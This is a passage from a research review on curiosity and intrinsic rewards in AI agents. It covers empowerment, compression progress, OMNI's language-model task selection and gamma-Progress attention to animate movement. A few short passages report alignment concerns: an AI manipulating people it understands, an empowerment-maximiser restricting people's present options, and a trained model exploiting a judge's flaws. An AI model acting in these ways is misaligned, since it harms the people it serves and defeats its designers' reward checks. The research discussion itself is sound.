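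Cannell describes two loopholes of this type. In a world made of text, a command that repeats the agent's input would nearly maximise the agent's influence on what it observes, and in a three-dimensional world a mirror would do much the same. He recommends measuring influence on the world's state instead of on the agent's observations. This removes the mirror's advantage, but a tray of pebbles would keep its advantage because the arrangement of the pebbles is a state of the world. He also suggests in the comments that an agent could give extra weight to people when it computes empowerment. This might work, but the designer would be adding people to the reward by hand, which is close to what Byrnes proposes.

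### Byrnes's answer to empowerment

Byrnes replied in the comments that a separate empowerment drive is unnecessary, because a curious agent will learn that skills, tools and allies help it get what it wants, and will then pursue them for that reason. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, he adds that infants cannot realistically work out which actions will increase their empowerment. He thinks evolution instead gave them simpler drives, such as a fear of heights, which together approximate an empowerment drive.

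Cannell disagrees. He argues that infants do not know how to control their own limbs either, yet they learn to. He thinks a single general signal teaches a child to control whatever matters around it, whether that is the position of an arm or a parent's belief.

Research on artificial agents partly supports Byrnes's narrower point about computation. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) notes that empowerment is difficult to optimise in practice, because the usual methods need extensive modelling assumptions that do not scale to the complex settings of deep reinforcement learning. Cannell acknowledges that most of the worlds in his examples are simple, and that many of the agents knew in advance how those worlds worked. He concludes that curiosity comes before control, because an untrained agent cannot steer towards empowered states until it can predict what its own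 actions will do. But Byrnes thinks curiosity needs direction at the beginning of training, when empowerment cannot yet provide it.

The two drives can also conflict later on. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) summarises a talk in which the researcher David Abel paired empowerment with its mirror image, plasticity, which is the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. Abel proved that no agent can maximise both at once, so an agent that maximises its control must be less than maximally responsive to what it observes.

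### Interestingness as expected compression progress

Cannell's answer is to change the drive, but a better kind of curiosity might also abandon pointless patterns by itself. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, May 2026) gives the most developed formal account of when to abandon a pattern. It starts from the idea that finding a regularity in data makes it possible to describe the data in fewer bits. Compression progress is the number of bits saved. Earlier measures, such as learning progress, track how much an agent has already gained. Herrmann and Schmidhuber instead define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect if it spends more effort.

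They write B for the compressed record of everything the agent has experienced and o for a new object. What counts is how far the two can shrink together. Suppose that B takes up 1,000 bits and o takes up 200 (the numbers and examples are invented). There are three basic possibilities, which can also occur in mixtures:

- The object is random relative to B. A recording of static still needs its 200 bits, and the total stays at 1,200.
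- The object is compressible by itself. A tiled pattern shrinks from 200 bits to 50, for a total of 1,050.
- The object and B are compressible together. Say that B contains weeks of unexplained noises from next door, and o is the neighbour's daily timetable. The timetable may still need its 200 bits, but with its help the record of the noises shrinks by 300, for a total of 900.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber reserve the phrase "interesting in context" for objects of the kind that the timetable illustrates.

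They then ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They describe data in two parts, a model that captures the regularities and a remainder that fills in the details. Allowing a more complex model sometimes shortens the whole description, and they call this a drop. Suppose the agent knows the best description for every model complexity below t bits, and the last drop came at m bits. The difference t − m is the stagnation length. If the data come from a source that produces random bits, or from one that runs random programs, the result is

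probability of another drop ≈ 2^(−(t − m) + O(log n)),

where n is the length of the data in bits. Each additional bit of model complexity without a drop halves the chance of another.

The O(log n) term is a correction of unspecified size that grows with the logarithm of n. For a million bits of data, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so the correction could change the probability by a factor of a million or more. The halving is informative only when the stagnation length is much greater than the correction.

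The formula also measures stagnation in model complexity rather than in time. To convert one into the other, Herrmann and Schmidhuber use the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any computable function, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible.

Expected progress depends on the assumed source of the data. Let k be the length of the best description so far. If k − t is 41 bits, assuming that the data come from a random program rather than random bits makes another drop in k about 40 times as likely and the expected progress about 410 times as large. Under a third assumption, which penalises programs that take long to run, the expected progress is close to zero, because a useful regularity would already have turned up. Under the first two assumptions, how recently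 the last drop occurred matters far more than the size or number of earlier drops. Many practical methods instead rely mainly on the size of the latest drop.

Because the theory concerns impossible running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran experiments on three simple systems capable of universal computation. One was Rule 110, on a ring of 512 cells. They treated each starting pattern of up to 25 bits as a program, which gave about 34 million programs, and ran each until a row appeared for a second time or 100,000 steps had passed. The repeated row was the program's output. When several programs produced the same output, a shorter program that took more steps counted as compression progress. The remaining progress fell towards zero as the number of steps since the last progress grew. The same happened in the other two systems, a string-rewriting scheme and a minimal programming language.

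These experiments support the rule about recent progress at realistic running times, but they do not involve a curious agent. Rule 110 served as the computer that produced the data, so the results do not show how long an agent would keep studying it.

### Whether boredom ends the Rule 110 habit

The simplest kind of agent would quickly stop making learning progress on Rule 110, although the rows would keep changing for ever. Its world model predicts each cell from the three cells above it. All eight combinations in the update table occur in the first four steps of the example above, so the model could make perfect predictions from the fifth step onwards.

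An agent with an ideal compressor would lose interest just as fast, because the rule, the starting row and the number of steps completely describe everything that follows. An agent that simulates Rule 110 internally has all three from the start.

The habit lasts longer in an agent that wants to predict distant rows without computing all the rows in between. It could discover the regular background first, then the gliders, and then what happens when two gliders meet. Each discovery would reduce the computation it needs and could bring a reward. Byrnes's phrase about deeper and deeper patterns fits this agent. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's result implies that it should leave after a long stretch without a discovery, but not while discoveries keep coming.

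Herrmann and Schmidhuber also name things in which discoveries may never stop: biological systems, weather and climate, certain fractals, and cellular automata such as Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional relative of Rule 110. Weather is close to Byrnes's example of clouds. In structured domains like these, they expect the whole history of progress to matter, so a long, steady run of progress would suggest more to come. They have not yet worked out formally which assumptions about the world would favour such things, so neither the proofs nor the experiments cover them.

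Boredom is also a limited remedy because an agent that tired of one beach could move on to the next and then to ants, responding correctly to boredom each time. Cannell objects that images of rocks, ants or trees do not contain endless complexity, because the eye delivers only a limited amount of information. This is a fair reply to the idea that one heap of pebbles could occupy an agent for ever, but Byrnes's worry does not require any single subject to do so.

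### Whether connecting new data to old favours people

The joint compression of new and old data is the part of Herrmann and Schmidhuber's account that comes closest to answering Byrnes. An agent can use a neighbour's habits to explain footsteps, lights and closed doors all at once, but it can't use rows of Rule 110 to explain anything it has seen or heard. An agent rewarded for compressing its whole record should therefore prefer patterns that connect with the rest of its experience, and most of these are in the world around it.

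The advantage of joint compression depends on what the agent's record already contains. At the start of training, the agent has almost no past for a new object to explain, so it must judge objects by how compressible they are on their own. If it spends that period on Rule 110, its record fills with rows of Rule 110, and the next object that connects with the record may well be another cellular automaton. Joint compression therefore helps least early in training, when, according to Byrnes, the agent needs the most direction.

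Curiosity that resists noise does not inherently favour people either. A tide table shortens a log of water levels just as a neighbour's timetable shortens a log of noises. Whether such curiosity favours people depends on how much of the agent's experience they cause.

Cannell argues that speech is the dominant complex sound in an infant's surroundings and that any competent learner would come to model it. An innate speech detector might speed this up, but he does not think it necessary. Birdsong is rarer and less interesting in most children's lives. He adds that other rewards affect where curiosity leads. For example, a child who depends on adults for food will spend a lot of time near them and have much to learn about them.

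Frequent exposure makes a subject easier to learn, which weakens Byrnes's argument from what children learn. Children may learn language rather than pebble patterns because adults talk to them all day. But then what they learn depends on their surroundings and bodily needs, and an artificial agent may share neither. A robot alone on a beach would hear no speech, and a general reward for compression would give it no reason to look for any.

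Neither Cannell nor Byrnes expects curiosity alone to be enough, but they disagree about whether the missing part is general, like empowerment, or specific to people.

### What the dispute means for the design of an AI's reward

If Byrnes is right, designers who want a capable agent will have to add a term to its reward that favours people or language. He expects this to be easy, because a classifier that detects human speech with reasonable accuracy would be enough, and such classifiers already exist. The term has to be crude because the designer writes it before the agent has learned anything, so it cannot refer to the agent's own concept of a person. Byrnes makes the same point about the genome, which cannot specify in advance which cells of the cortex will come to represent faces. A reward for hearing speech would also reward listening to a radio, so it could only get the agent started.

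Such a term would make an agent attend to people without making it care about them. Byrnes separates the instincts behind sympathy, guilt and loyalty from those that general intelligence requires. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand other people well enough to manipulate them. He expects developers, by default, to build in whatever makes their systems capable and leave out the social instincts, partly because nobody yet knows how they work.

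Cannell agrees that an agent with only general drives would be powerful but not aligned with human interests. He proposes that the AI increase people's empowerment instead of its own. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* takes a similar approach, rewarding an AI for increasing the influence a human's actions have on the environment. The designers then do not need to know what the human wants, but they must tell the system which actions are the human's. Byrnes objects that an AI that always tries to give people more options later has a reason to stop them from using the options they have now. Cannell would avoid this by fixing a date by which people should be empowered, or by adding a learned model of what they want in the short term.

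Herrmann and Schmidhuber have a different goal, a system that goes on improving without people choosing what it learns. They want it to recognise promising subjects that human intuition has not yet explored, so they doubt that a language model's assessment of what is interesting can replace the system's own. For them, a built-in preference for people could be a handicap. The designer of a household robot would have the opposite concern, because a robot that spends hours studying gravel learns nothing in that time about the people it is supposed to help.

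## A test with tasks that are learnable but pointless

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) built an environment similar to the game full of side quests in which Byrnes expected curiosity to fail. Their agent could practise 15 worthwhile tasks, 90 trivial variations on them and 1,023 tasks at which it would always fail. They compared choosing the agent's next task by learning progress alone with choosing it by learning progress plus a language model's judgement of which tasks were interesting.

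### Worthwhile, trivial and impossible tasks

The game was Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player collects materials and turns them into tools. Many tasks depend on earlier ones. For example, a pickaxe requires a table, and a table requires wood. At the start of each attempt, the agent receives the name of one task and earns a reward of +1 for completing it.

For the worthwhile tasks, Zhang and colleagues used the 15 of the game's 22 tasks that had nothing to do with survival. The trivial tasks were versions of these with a number added, such as collecting seven pieces of wood or making three stone swords. The impossible tasks represented everything far beyond the agent's ability, and the researchers simply recorded a success rate of zero for each.

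The impossible tasks resemble a noisy screen because the agent never improves at them with practice. The agent can learn the trivial tasks, so a noise filter would not remove them. Crafter is therefore a more direct test than the noisy mazes of whether resisting noise leads an agent to what matters.

### How learning progress and GPT-3 chose the next task

Learning progress here means a change in the agent's success rate, not a fall in a world model's error. The researchers computed it for every task as follows:

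1. They tested the agent at intervals and rescaled its success rate so that random behaviour would score 0 and perfect performance 1.
2. They kept a running average of these scores, in which each new score counted for a tenth, and then averaged that average again in the same way to get a slower one.
3. They passed both averages through the function f(p) = 0.9p / (0.8p + 0.1), which stretches the differences between low success rates.
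4. They took the absolute difference between the two results.

The stretching makes a gap between 10% and 20% count for about 0.19, while a gap between 80% and 90% counts for only 0.015. The score uses the absolute difference, so a task that the agent is forgetting also scores. The agent then practised high-scoring tasks more often.

The researchers also used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to judge which tasks were interesting. They first put the task with the highest success rate, such as collecting wood, into an "interesting" set. They then told GPT-3 that the agent could do this task well and asked which of the others were still interesting. Tasks that GPT-3 labelled boring, such as collecting two pieces of wood, went into a "boring" set. The researchers added the remaining task with the highest success rate, perhaps placing a table, to the interesting set and repeated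 the process until every task had a label. They then multiplied the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001.

That factor has a large effect. If all 105 learnable tasks showed equal progress, learning progress alone would give the worthwhile tasks a seventh of the practice that went to learnable tasks. With correct labels, they would get more than 99% of it.

### What the agents learned

Zhang and colleagues trained each agent for 100 million steps and repeated every experiment ten times. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at it at least 20% of the time. The medians were:

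| | Random choice | Learning progress | Learning progress and GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile tasks learned, out of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| All tasks learned | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Average success on worthwhile tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| Average success on worthwhile and trivial tasks | 3% | 42% | 56% |

Learning progress was good at steering the agent away from the impossible tasks, which explains most of its lead over random choice. It was worse at steering the agent away from the trivial tasks, which took up much of the agent's practice. The agent still learned nine worthwhile tasks, so the trivial ones slowed it down but did not trap it as a noisy television can.

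The agent guided by GPT-3 also learned more of the trivial tasks, about 68 against 46, although it rarely practised them. An agent that is good at finding wood can collect several pieces without special training. The trivial tasks were therefore redundant with the worthwhile ones rather than unrelated to them. Byrnes's pebbles would probably waste more of an agent's training, because studying their patterns teaches it nothing about making a pickaxe.

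The same ranking appeared in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows chains of up to five instructions. Out of 1,364 tasks, the agent learned one with random choice, four with learning progress, and eight with learning progress and GPT-4. In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks itself and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. That agent learned 13 tasks, compared with two for learning progress and none for random choice. But the other two agents were given randomly assembled tasks, most of which were too hard, so the kitchen experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4's tasks helped because they were more interesting or because they were easier.

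### Who decided what was boring

The experimenters decided which tasks were worthwhile before the experiment began. This makes the score on the 15 worthwhile tasks somewhat circular, although the agent guided by GPT-3 also did better when the score included every task.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced GPT-3's labels with their own and got almost the same results. They take this as evidence that language models capture what people find interesting. However, their instructions to GPT-3 contained three worked examples. One showed that an agent able to collect wood should find two or three pieces of wood boring, so GPT-3 only had to extend that rule.

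The researchers also applied that rule without GPT-3, using a simpler program that grouped tasks by the similarity of their descriptions, and it did about as well. It fell behind when they added 105 compound tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. The program tended to treat a compound task as new because its description was longer, even if the agent could already do both parts. GPT-3 made this mistake less often. In a shorter experiment, the agent using GPT-3 learned 11 worthwhile tasks, compared with nine for the agent using learning progress alone. The results on the compound tasks are therefore better evidence than the main experiment that knowledge drawn from human writing helps.

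### From choosing tasks to inventing them

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, gave language models a larger role. One model proposes a task in words, and another writes the code for a simulated world and a reward. A further check compares the proposal with similar earlier tasks and discards it if it is not interestingly new. A simulated robot then trains on the tasks that remain. After the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both. In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the check rejected one as uninteresting.

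The researchers compared this system with a version that neither asked for interesting tasks nor checked for them. The full system produced a wider variety of tasks, but that doesn't show the tasks were more worthwhile. The comparison used three runs per version, and the robot did no training in them. The researchers' measure of progress did involve training, but it counted a task only if a language model rated it interesting, which favours a system that selects tasks in the same way.

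*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it measures success on problems that the system did not choose. One language model generates theorems for another to prove, and a program checks the proofs. The first model receives a higher reward for harder theorems, as long as the solver sometimes proves them. With this reward alone, more than 80% of the generated theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "this or that", many of them long and convoluted, and they did not help the solver with the 3,323 target problems.

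The researchers then multiplied the reward by a score from a third model, the Guide, which rated how clear each theorem was and how closely it related to an unsolved target. The share of "or" conclusions stayed close to the share in the targets. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more targets than a related 671-billion-parameter model solved in four attempts at each.

This result resembles the Crafter one, but the reward measured difficulty rather than learning progress, so the result does not show that a true measure of progress would also have failed. The Guide's taste came only partly from its training on text. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, identified flaws in the invented theorems and rewrote the Guide's instructions to give theorems with those flaws lower scores.

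Other systems use language models, but not to judge what is worthwhile. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trained one to predict an agent's success on goals described in words, and computed learning progress from changes in those predictions. The model treats growing one plant as similar to growing another, so practice on one goal updates the estimate for similar goals. *MAGELLAN* was the only method to reach 90% success in every category of goal without groupings supplied by experts. But 80% of the goals were impossible and none were deliberately pointless, so the experiment tested the filtering of impossible goals, which had already worked in Crafter. *RetroAgent* (2026) rewards an attempt, even a failed one, if its estimated progress on a task exceeds the previous best, but it still relies on tasks supplied from outside.

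### Where language models misjudge interest

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) compared language models' ratings of mathematics problems with people's. On problems written by people, the models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in the human averages. For comparison, ratings from one half of the human group accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's ratings.

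The agreement largely disappeared on problems that language models had written. The best model's ratings of these problems had a correlation of 0.34 with people's ratings, and the sample was too small to rule out chance. The main comparison had only 18 problems, but the drop in agreement matters for systems like OMNI-EPIC, where language models both write and judge the tasks.

The reasoning models in the study also gave almost the same ratings for interest as for difficulty, while people distinguished the two much more. A judge whose interest ratings track difficulty adds little to a system that already measures difficulty. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to improve as language models do, but in this study, GPT-5's spread of ratings matched people's less closely than that of the much smaller Mistral 7B.

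Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that a model rewarded for tasks that a judge rates as interesting may learn to exploit the judge's flaws. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a similar problem with answers. The fixed language model that scored them tended to favour longer ones, so the model in training wrote longer and longer answers unless the researchers controlled the length. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) adds that models that invent their own tasks tend to produce familiar, tidy ones close to their training data and neglect rare but demanding ones.

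### Whether what teaches a person also teaches a machine

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that its approach will generalise. In their view, it chooses tasks based on what a human would want to learn next. Those tasks may not suit a machine, because people and current AI systems learn differently and start from different knowledge. A language model also has no special insight into what it could itself still learn to compress, so it can only apply an outside standard.

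In one OMNI experiment, the researchers added synonyms to Crafter, so that "gather wood" and "collect wood" named the same task. GPT-3 labelled the synonyms boring, as most people would. But the agent had no prior knowledge of English, so it had to learn each new wording. Guided by GPT-3, it learned 307 tasks in all, hardly more than the 302 it learned from learning progress alone. With the researchers' own labels, it learned 389.

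The best reply to Herrmann and Schmidhuber is that a judge can allow for a learner unlike a human if it has a description of that learner. In the same experiment, when the researchers told GPT-3 that the agent did not understand synonyms, GPT-3 labelled them interesting and the total rose to 393. In preliminary trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also changed their labels after receiving the agent's success rates, without a person explaining the problem. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a judge could go beyond human data if it sees a growing record of the system's discoveries, but they have not tested this.

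The reply works when someone knows what is unusual about the learner or when the success rates show it. In the synonym experiment, the researchers had their own labels to compare with GPT-3's. Nobody would have such labels in the unexplored fields Herrmann and Schmidhuber have in mind.

Another answer is to measure what teaches the machine directly. *CompassPlay* (2026) calculates the direction in which training on a new task would change the learner's parameters, and compares it with the direction for a set of reference tasks:

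reward = cos(direction for the new task, direction for the reference tasks).

The reward is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. Two tasks of equal difficulty can therefore earn different rewards. In an experiment with invented programming tasks, this reward led to scores 1.5 percentage points higher on programming tests and 2.7 points higher on mathematics tests than a reward based on difficulty.

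No judge's taste is involved, but people still choose the reference tasks. In a theorem-proving experiment, the model that invented theorems could see the reference theorems, and by the 75th round 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies of them. Adding a reward for novelty brought this share below 0.5%. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes G-Zero, a system that also replaces the outside judge with a signal from the learner, in this case how much a hint changes the solver's predictions. A signal like this shows that something affects the learner, but a pointless task, such as learning a new pattern of pebbles, would affect it too.

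Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow that all general intelligences might eventually come to share a sense of what is interesting. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) offers some evidence of how much people share this sense by examining which theorems mathematicians single out in a large library of computer-checked proofs. Simple features, such as the length of a theorem's statement and proof, predicted these choices about as well as a language model given the proofs. The model did better only on curated lists, which Gangloff attributes to its having learned about the results that people teach and survey. A single set of feature weights worked almost as well for three different ways of singling theorems out.

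This suggests that human interest partly follows structure that a machine could measure for itself. However, Gangloff had to learn the weights from human choices, and notes that people within one culture may agree only because they have learned together to value the same things.

### Whether curiosity still steers the agent

In OMNI, GPT-3's labels, which draw on a prior from human writing, determine which tasks the agent practises seriously. Learning progress, the curiosity signal, determines when it practises them. Progress can almost never outweigh a label, because a task labelled boring would need a thousand times the progress weight of an interesting one to get the same amount of practice.

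The prior is even stronger in OMNI-EPIC, where language models write the tasks, the worlds and the rewards. The system considers what the robot has learned or failed to learn, but it does not rank tasks by learning progress. *MAGELLAN* is closer to curiosity because it chooses goals by estimated learning progress, using the language model's knowledge of which goals are alike to help make the estimate. Designers have final control over all of these systems. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) observes that even an agent that sets its own goals does so within the limits of its implementation and instructions.

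OMNI's success therefore supports Byrnes's view that curiosity needs direction, and shows that human writing can provide some of it. But GPT-3 classified tasks by their names, and the agent started with a complete list of them. An agent that sees only a camera image has no such list, so something else would have to divide the scene into things worth naming before a language model could pick out the interesting ones.

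## A simulated room where learning progress picks out animate movement

In Crafter, GPT-3 could pick out the worthwhile tasks because it had learned from human writing. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) used no such model in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*. They put a curious agent in a simulated room with moving spheres and rewarded it only for learning progress. The agent spent far more time watching spheres that moved like living things than watching one that moved at random. This is the strongest evidence that noise-robust curiosity can lead an agent to other agents without rewarding it specifically for finding them.

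Kim and colleagues give the example of an infant on a playground bench. A ball on the ground does nothing, a merry-go-round repeats itself and rustling leaves move at random, so the infant soon stops making progress in learning to predict them. A parent's face changes in complicated ways that the infant can learn to anticipate. They reason that other agents generally fall into this "sweet spot" of being complex but learnable, so an agent that seeks learning progress should come to watch them. Animate attention, a preference for watching things that move as living agents do, would then need no special drive of the kind Byrnes proposes.

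### Seven ways for a sphere to move

The agent sits at the centre of the room and can only turn. At each step it rotates left or right by 12, 24, 48 or 96 degrees, or stays still. Each quarter of the room contains some ordinary objects, such as a teddy bear or a surfboard, and one kind of behaviour, performed by one or two spheres. The agent can see at most one behaviour at a time. The spheres have no faces or other markings, so the agent can tell them apart only by how they move.

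Three of the behaviours imitate inanimate things:

- A static sphere never moves.
- A periodic sphere goes back and forth between two points, much as a fan does.
- A noise sphere takes steps of a fixed size in random directions.

The other four imitate living things:

- A reaching sphere visits the objects in its quarter one after another. The objects change places from time to time, so predicting the sphere's path requires knowing where they are.
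- In chasing, one sphere pursues another, which escapes to a new spot when it comes too close to the edge.
- A peekaboo sphere hides behind an object when the agent looks at it, peeks out if the agent keeps looking, and comes out when the agent looks away.
- In mimicry, one sphere moves at random and another mirrors its path after a delay.

Each animate behaviour has a regular version and a more random one, which makes eight in all. The researchers tested each of the eight separately in a mixed room, alongside one static, one periodic and one noise behaviour, and in a noisy room, alongside three noise spheres.

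### Comparing the world model with an average of its past selves

The agent's world model predicts where the spheres will go next and whether they will be in view. The reward, called γ-Progress (gamma-progress), compares the current model with an old one on the same observations:

intrinsic reward = error of the old model − error of the current model.

After each training update, the old model moves slightly towards the current one:

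old weights ← γ × old weights + (1 − γ) × current weights.

Kim and colleagues set γ to 0.9995, so each update closed one two-thousandth of the gap between the two models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The agent made ten updates for every 40 steps it took in the room, which left the old model about 8,000 steps behind on average.

γ-Progress keeps an old model and runs it, whereas Learning Progress Monitoring only estimates the old model's error. An earlier method, δ-Progress, also runs an old model, but that model is an exact copy from δ updates ago, so the agent has to store every copy in between. Kim and colleagues found storing more than three copies impractical and used the copy from one update ago.

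An example with invented numbers shows why a slow average helps. A model has to learn that a sphere is at position 1. It first predicts 0, and each update halves the distance between its prediction and the true position. The error is the square of that distance, and γ is 0.8 to keep the example short.

| Updates so far | Current model's guess | Old model's guess | γ-Progress | δ-Progress, one update back |
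|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.02 | less than 0.001 |

δ-Progress almost disappears after a few updates, while γ-Progress fades gradually and gives the agent time to act on it. With either method, as with other measures of learning progress, the reward for watching a noise sphere soon averages zero.

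### Which agents learned, and where they looked

Kim and colleagues scored each agent on the final accuracy of its world model relative to an agent that turned at random, so a score of 2 means half the random agent's error. They also counted how many of the eight animate behaviours led to one of two failures. An agent counted as fixated on noise if its ratio of animate to inanimate attention in the noisy room was more than two standard deviations below the random agent's. It counted as indifferent if its ratio in the mixed room was within two standard deviations of the random agent's.

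| Intrinsic reward | Score, mixed room | Score, noisy room | Fixated on noise | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| δ-Progress | 2.2 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Random network distillation | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The lead of γ-Progress is large but imprecise. Its standard error was 3.57 in the mixed room and 5.29 in the noisy one, and the published learning curves show only the best five of ten runs. The score also favours agents that watch animate spheres, because it counted only predictions of the animate behaviour in the noisy room and left out the noise sphere in the mixed room. These exclusions are reasonable, since no agent could learn to predict the noise, but they mean that accuracy and attention are not independent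 evidence.

The result for ensemble disagreement is surprising, because disagreement should fade once all the models have learned the same average. But Kim and colleagues observed that their models did not settle on a common prediction for the noise spheres. Their ensemble had only three models, because memory was limited. Plan2Explore, which also rewards disagreement, handled random colours better in the grid worlds of Joseph and colleagues, so how well disagreement resists noise seems to depend on the details of the setup.

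δ-Progress bears most directly on whether avoiding noise is enough. It never fixated on noise, yet with seven of the eight animate behaviours, it directed the agent's gaze about as well as chance. The researchers explain that the two models it compared were often too similar to give a useful signal. Even in a room where the only difficult and learnable thing was animate, an agent could ignore the noise and still fail to find it.

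With γ-Progress, attention to the animate behaviour typically rose early, then fell as the agent's predictions became accurate. Kim and colleagues analysed 371 runs to see what determined the ratio of time spent on the animate behaviour to time spent on noise. With regular reaching as the animate behaviour, the estimated ratio was 0.8 for an agent turning at random, and γ-Progress raised it by 2.24, to about 3.

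For much of training, how much an agent had watched the animate spheres predicted its final accuracy better than its accuracy up to that point did. This fits the idea that watching them led to the later improvement, but it does not isolate the effect of looking. The researchers suggest that early attention is predictive because it indicates which curiosity reward the agent has.

### Twelve adults and some rolling robots

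*Learning in Social Environments with Curious Neural Agents* (Sano, De Freitas and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot study by the same team in which twelve adults wore eye trackers while spherical robots on a mat performed static, periodic, random and animate behaviours. The adults looked most at the animate robots. A γ-Progress agent that had to predict virtual versions of the robots divided its attention in a similar way.

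Based on the simulations, Sano and colleagues suggest that attention to animate things may come from a general process of curiosity, rather than from a built-in brain module for detecting living things, as a standard hypothesis holds. This is a bold conclusion, and the pilot adds little support for it. Kim and colleagues call the pilot too limited to decide which model describes people best. Adults have also spent their lives among other people, so we cannot tell from their gaze whether the preference was innate or learned. Infants are better subjects for that question, and they too attend to some kinds of lifelike movement.

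### What the designers gave the agent

An agent that starts from a camera image must first work out which parts of the image belong to the same object. Kim and colleagues removed this step by converting each image into the coordinates of the spheres and objects in view. They also designed the world model around which spheres interacted, so a chaser and its target shared a network and a noise sphere had its own.

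Kim and colleagues added the second piece of help, separate networks, only after a single network for all the spheres failed. In a later comparison on fixed data, separate networks predicted the spheres significantly better. The researchers think this is because a single network picks up accidental correlations between unrelated movements.

However, the grouping does not seem to explain where the agent looked. In the analysis of 371 runs, the choice between one network and several had no significant effect on attention, either alone or combined with γ-Progress. The coordinates are harder to rule out as an explanation, because every agent received them.

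The definition of error also limited what could interest the agent. The model used the positions of the teddy bears and surfboards as input, but it was trained to predict only the spheres. It could make no progress on the furniture, the shadows or the pattern of the walls, so learning progress could not draw the agent's attention to them. An agent that predicts whole camera images could make progress on all of these. Byrnes's examples of pebbles and clouds are also the kind of thing the model was not trained to predict, so the experiment leaves his argument largely untested.

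### Whether "animate" means more than "hard but learnable"

In the mixed room, the static sphere was trivial to predict, the periodic sphere was easy and the noise sphere was impossible. Only the animate behaviour was both difficult and learnable, so an agent that sought living things would have looked in the same place as one that sought difficult, learnable patterns. The two would also have been indistinguishable in the noisy room, where the animate behaviour was the only thing to learn.

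The animate behaviours suggest that difficulty was enough to attract the agent's curiosity. In mimicry, the leading sphere moves exactly like a noise sphere. The pair is learnable because the other sphere copies it after a delay, and a machine that repeated a signal after a pause would produce the same movements. A reaching sphere in its regular version could be a delivery cart following a list of stops. The researchers call these behaviours animate because animals and people inspired them, but the world model receives only coordinates.

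Peekaboo is the most social of the behaviours because it is the only one that responds to the curious agent. But in the analysis of 371 runs, agents attended to peekaboo no more, relative to noise, than to regular reaching. This gives no sign that they valued a response to their gaze, though the comparison combined all the curiosity rewards and so could miss an effect specific to γ-Progress.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a complex inanimate mechanism. For example, a sphere could run along a branching track whose switches change according to how often it has passed them. Its path would be complicated but completely regular, and it would have no goal and respond to nobody. The experiment could go as follows:

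1. Train a world model on the mechanism alone and another on a chasing pair alone, and record how fast their errors fall.
2. Adjust the number of switches until the two error curves match.
3. Put both behaviours in a room with a noise sphere and a static one, and let a γ-Progress agent choose where to look.
4. Repeat the test with a mechanism that takes longer to learn than the chase, and with one that takes less time.

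If the agent prefers the chase when the curves match, something about animate movement other than its learnability attracts the agent. If its preference follows the curves, "animate attention" is a misleading name for what Kim and colleagues observed. The second result is much more likely, because γ-Progress is computed only from the errors of two models. A similar test for peekaboo could use mechanisms that respond to gaze, such as a lamp that switches off when the agent looks at it.

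The original finding would still matter if a test favoured learnability, because living things might be the main source of difficult but learnable movement in a child's surroundings. A general reward would then usually lead to them. Researchers could test this by filling a room with recordings of people, pets, traffic, machines, water and trees, in roughly the proportions a child meets them, and seeing which ones hold a γ-Progress agent's attention. This would test Byrnes's claim more directly than the matched mechanism would, because the claim concerns how many absorbing distractions the real world offers.

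A separate difficulty is that once the agent could predict the chase, it had no more reason to watch it than to watch the static sphere. A real person behaves in more varied ways than a scripted sphere and keeps changing, so the agent's interest might last much longer. But with γ-Progress, the agent would still find a familiar person less interesting than an unfamiliar machine. An agent meant to help someone has to keep watching after that person's habits become predictable.

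Later work has used γ-Progress in simulated animals, including fish. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 19 other intrinsic rewards in a simulated fruit fly. A reward for developing distinguishable habits matched real flies best. The training arenas contained obstacles and smells but no other flies, so the comparison does not test attention to animate things.

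### A partner, its shadow and a fixed object

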